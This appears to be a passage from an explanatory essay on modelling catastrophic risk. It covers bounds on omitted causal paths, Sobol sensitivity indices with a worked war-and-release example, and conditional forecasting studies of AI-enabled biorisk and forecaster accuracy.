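A modeller who can't estimate an omitted path may still be able to put an upper bound on its effect. Suppose the hotline might make governments careless about pathogens, but nobody thinks this could raise the probability of a release by more than one percentage point in war or peace. In the model, this would add at most 0.15 percentage points of risk, so the hotline would still be better than doing nothing. Similarly, if a feedback loop has a strength between 0 and 0.5 and the modeller has counted the initial effect and the first two returns, later returns add at most a seventh of that total.

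Limits on individual paths don't always give a useful limit on their total. A path with three steps that each have at most a 10% probability can add no more than 0.1 percentage points of risk. But a hundred such paths could together add as much as 10 points, nearly five times the total risk in the model.

### Finding the uncertain numbers that matter

Sensitivity analysis tests how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. One common method uses Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. These divide the variance of the result, a measure of how uncertain it is, between the inputs. For an input X and a result Y, they are

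first-order index = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

total-order index = 1 − Var(E[Y | all inputs except X]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the proportion of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X. The total-order index also includes the variance that X produces in combination with other inputs.

Suppose an analyst thinks the probability of war is either 10% or 30%, and the probability of a release in wartime is either 2% or 18%. All four combinations are equally likely, and the other numbers in the model stay the same. The total risk is 0.77%, 1.49%, 1.91% or 4.07%, and the average is 2.06%.

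| Uncertain input | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of war | 57% | 66% |
| Probability of a release in wartime | 34% | 43% |

The first-order indices leave out 9% of the variance, which comes from the interaction between the two inputs. Both total-order indices include that 9%, so they add up to more than 100%. An analyst with money for only one study should probably investigate the probability of war.

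These percentages don't measure how much war contributes to the risk. If historians established that the probability of war was exactly 20%, both of war's Sobol indices would fall to zero, but removing war would still lower the risk by 1.86 points. Sobol indices are a form of analysis of variance, so Lewontin's objection to inferring causes from variance applies to them too.

A total-order index near zero means that an input can take any value in its range without much effect on the result. A low first-order index doesn't show this, because the input might still matter a lot in combination with others. Neither index measures the effect of a path that the model leaves out. To test such a path, the analyst has to add it to the graph and give its strength a plausible range. In cases of complex cluelessness, that range may run from negative to positive.

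### Conditional forecasts

The historical record contains no existential catastrophes, so many of the numbers in a partial model have to come from judgement. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some other event happens. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* treats such forecasts as the numbers in a model. One person can use another's sequence of steps with different probabilities and see where the two disagree.

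An ordinary conditional forecast describes what to expect after observing an event, which may differ from the effect of causing it. To find a policy's effect, a forecaster therefore has to ask what would happen if somebody adopted it.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to find out which conditional questions are most informative. They interviewed 24 people, wrote 75 questions about AI and asked eight skilled forecasters how each answer would change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting websites. But this measures how much the forecasters expected to change their minds. Researchers can't start checking whether they do until the questions resolve.

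Research on biological risk offers an earlier, rougher check. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 top forecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most participants expected AI to match the team after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

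If the experts' conditional forecast described how people would react, estimates should then have risen towards 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters and experts a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median was still 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate. This is an imperfect test because the respondents were different and may not have known about o3's result. The result's early date could also have changed its meaning by suggesting that the test was easier than the experts had assumed.

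Parry and colleagues had a better test of whether forecasters understood one step in the causal chain. In a randomised trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had AI models and the internet, and others had only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group would complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, which were not significantly different statistically. Virologists were the furthest off, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group.

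After 65 of the respondents learned the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most people changed their estimate in the expected direction or not at all, which shows that their beliefs were fairly consistent, but not that either estimate was accurate.

Forecasters' general record is mixed. Of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 38 have resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably. Forecasters underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at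 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that level in July 2025. Accuracy on these short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, so we can't yet use it to judge whose estimates of existential risk to trust.

AI models can now answer far more conditional questions than a human panel could. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophic risk from a group of leading models, including how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on questions that researchers can score, but rare catastrophes provide very few such questions. Even fifty years without a major human-caused epidemic would only weakly favor an estimate of 0.3% annual risk over one of 1.5%, because that outcome is less than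 twice as likely at the lower risk.
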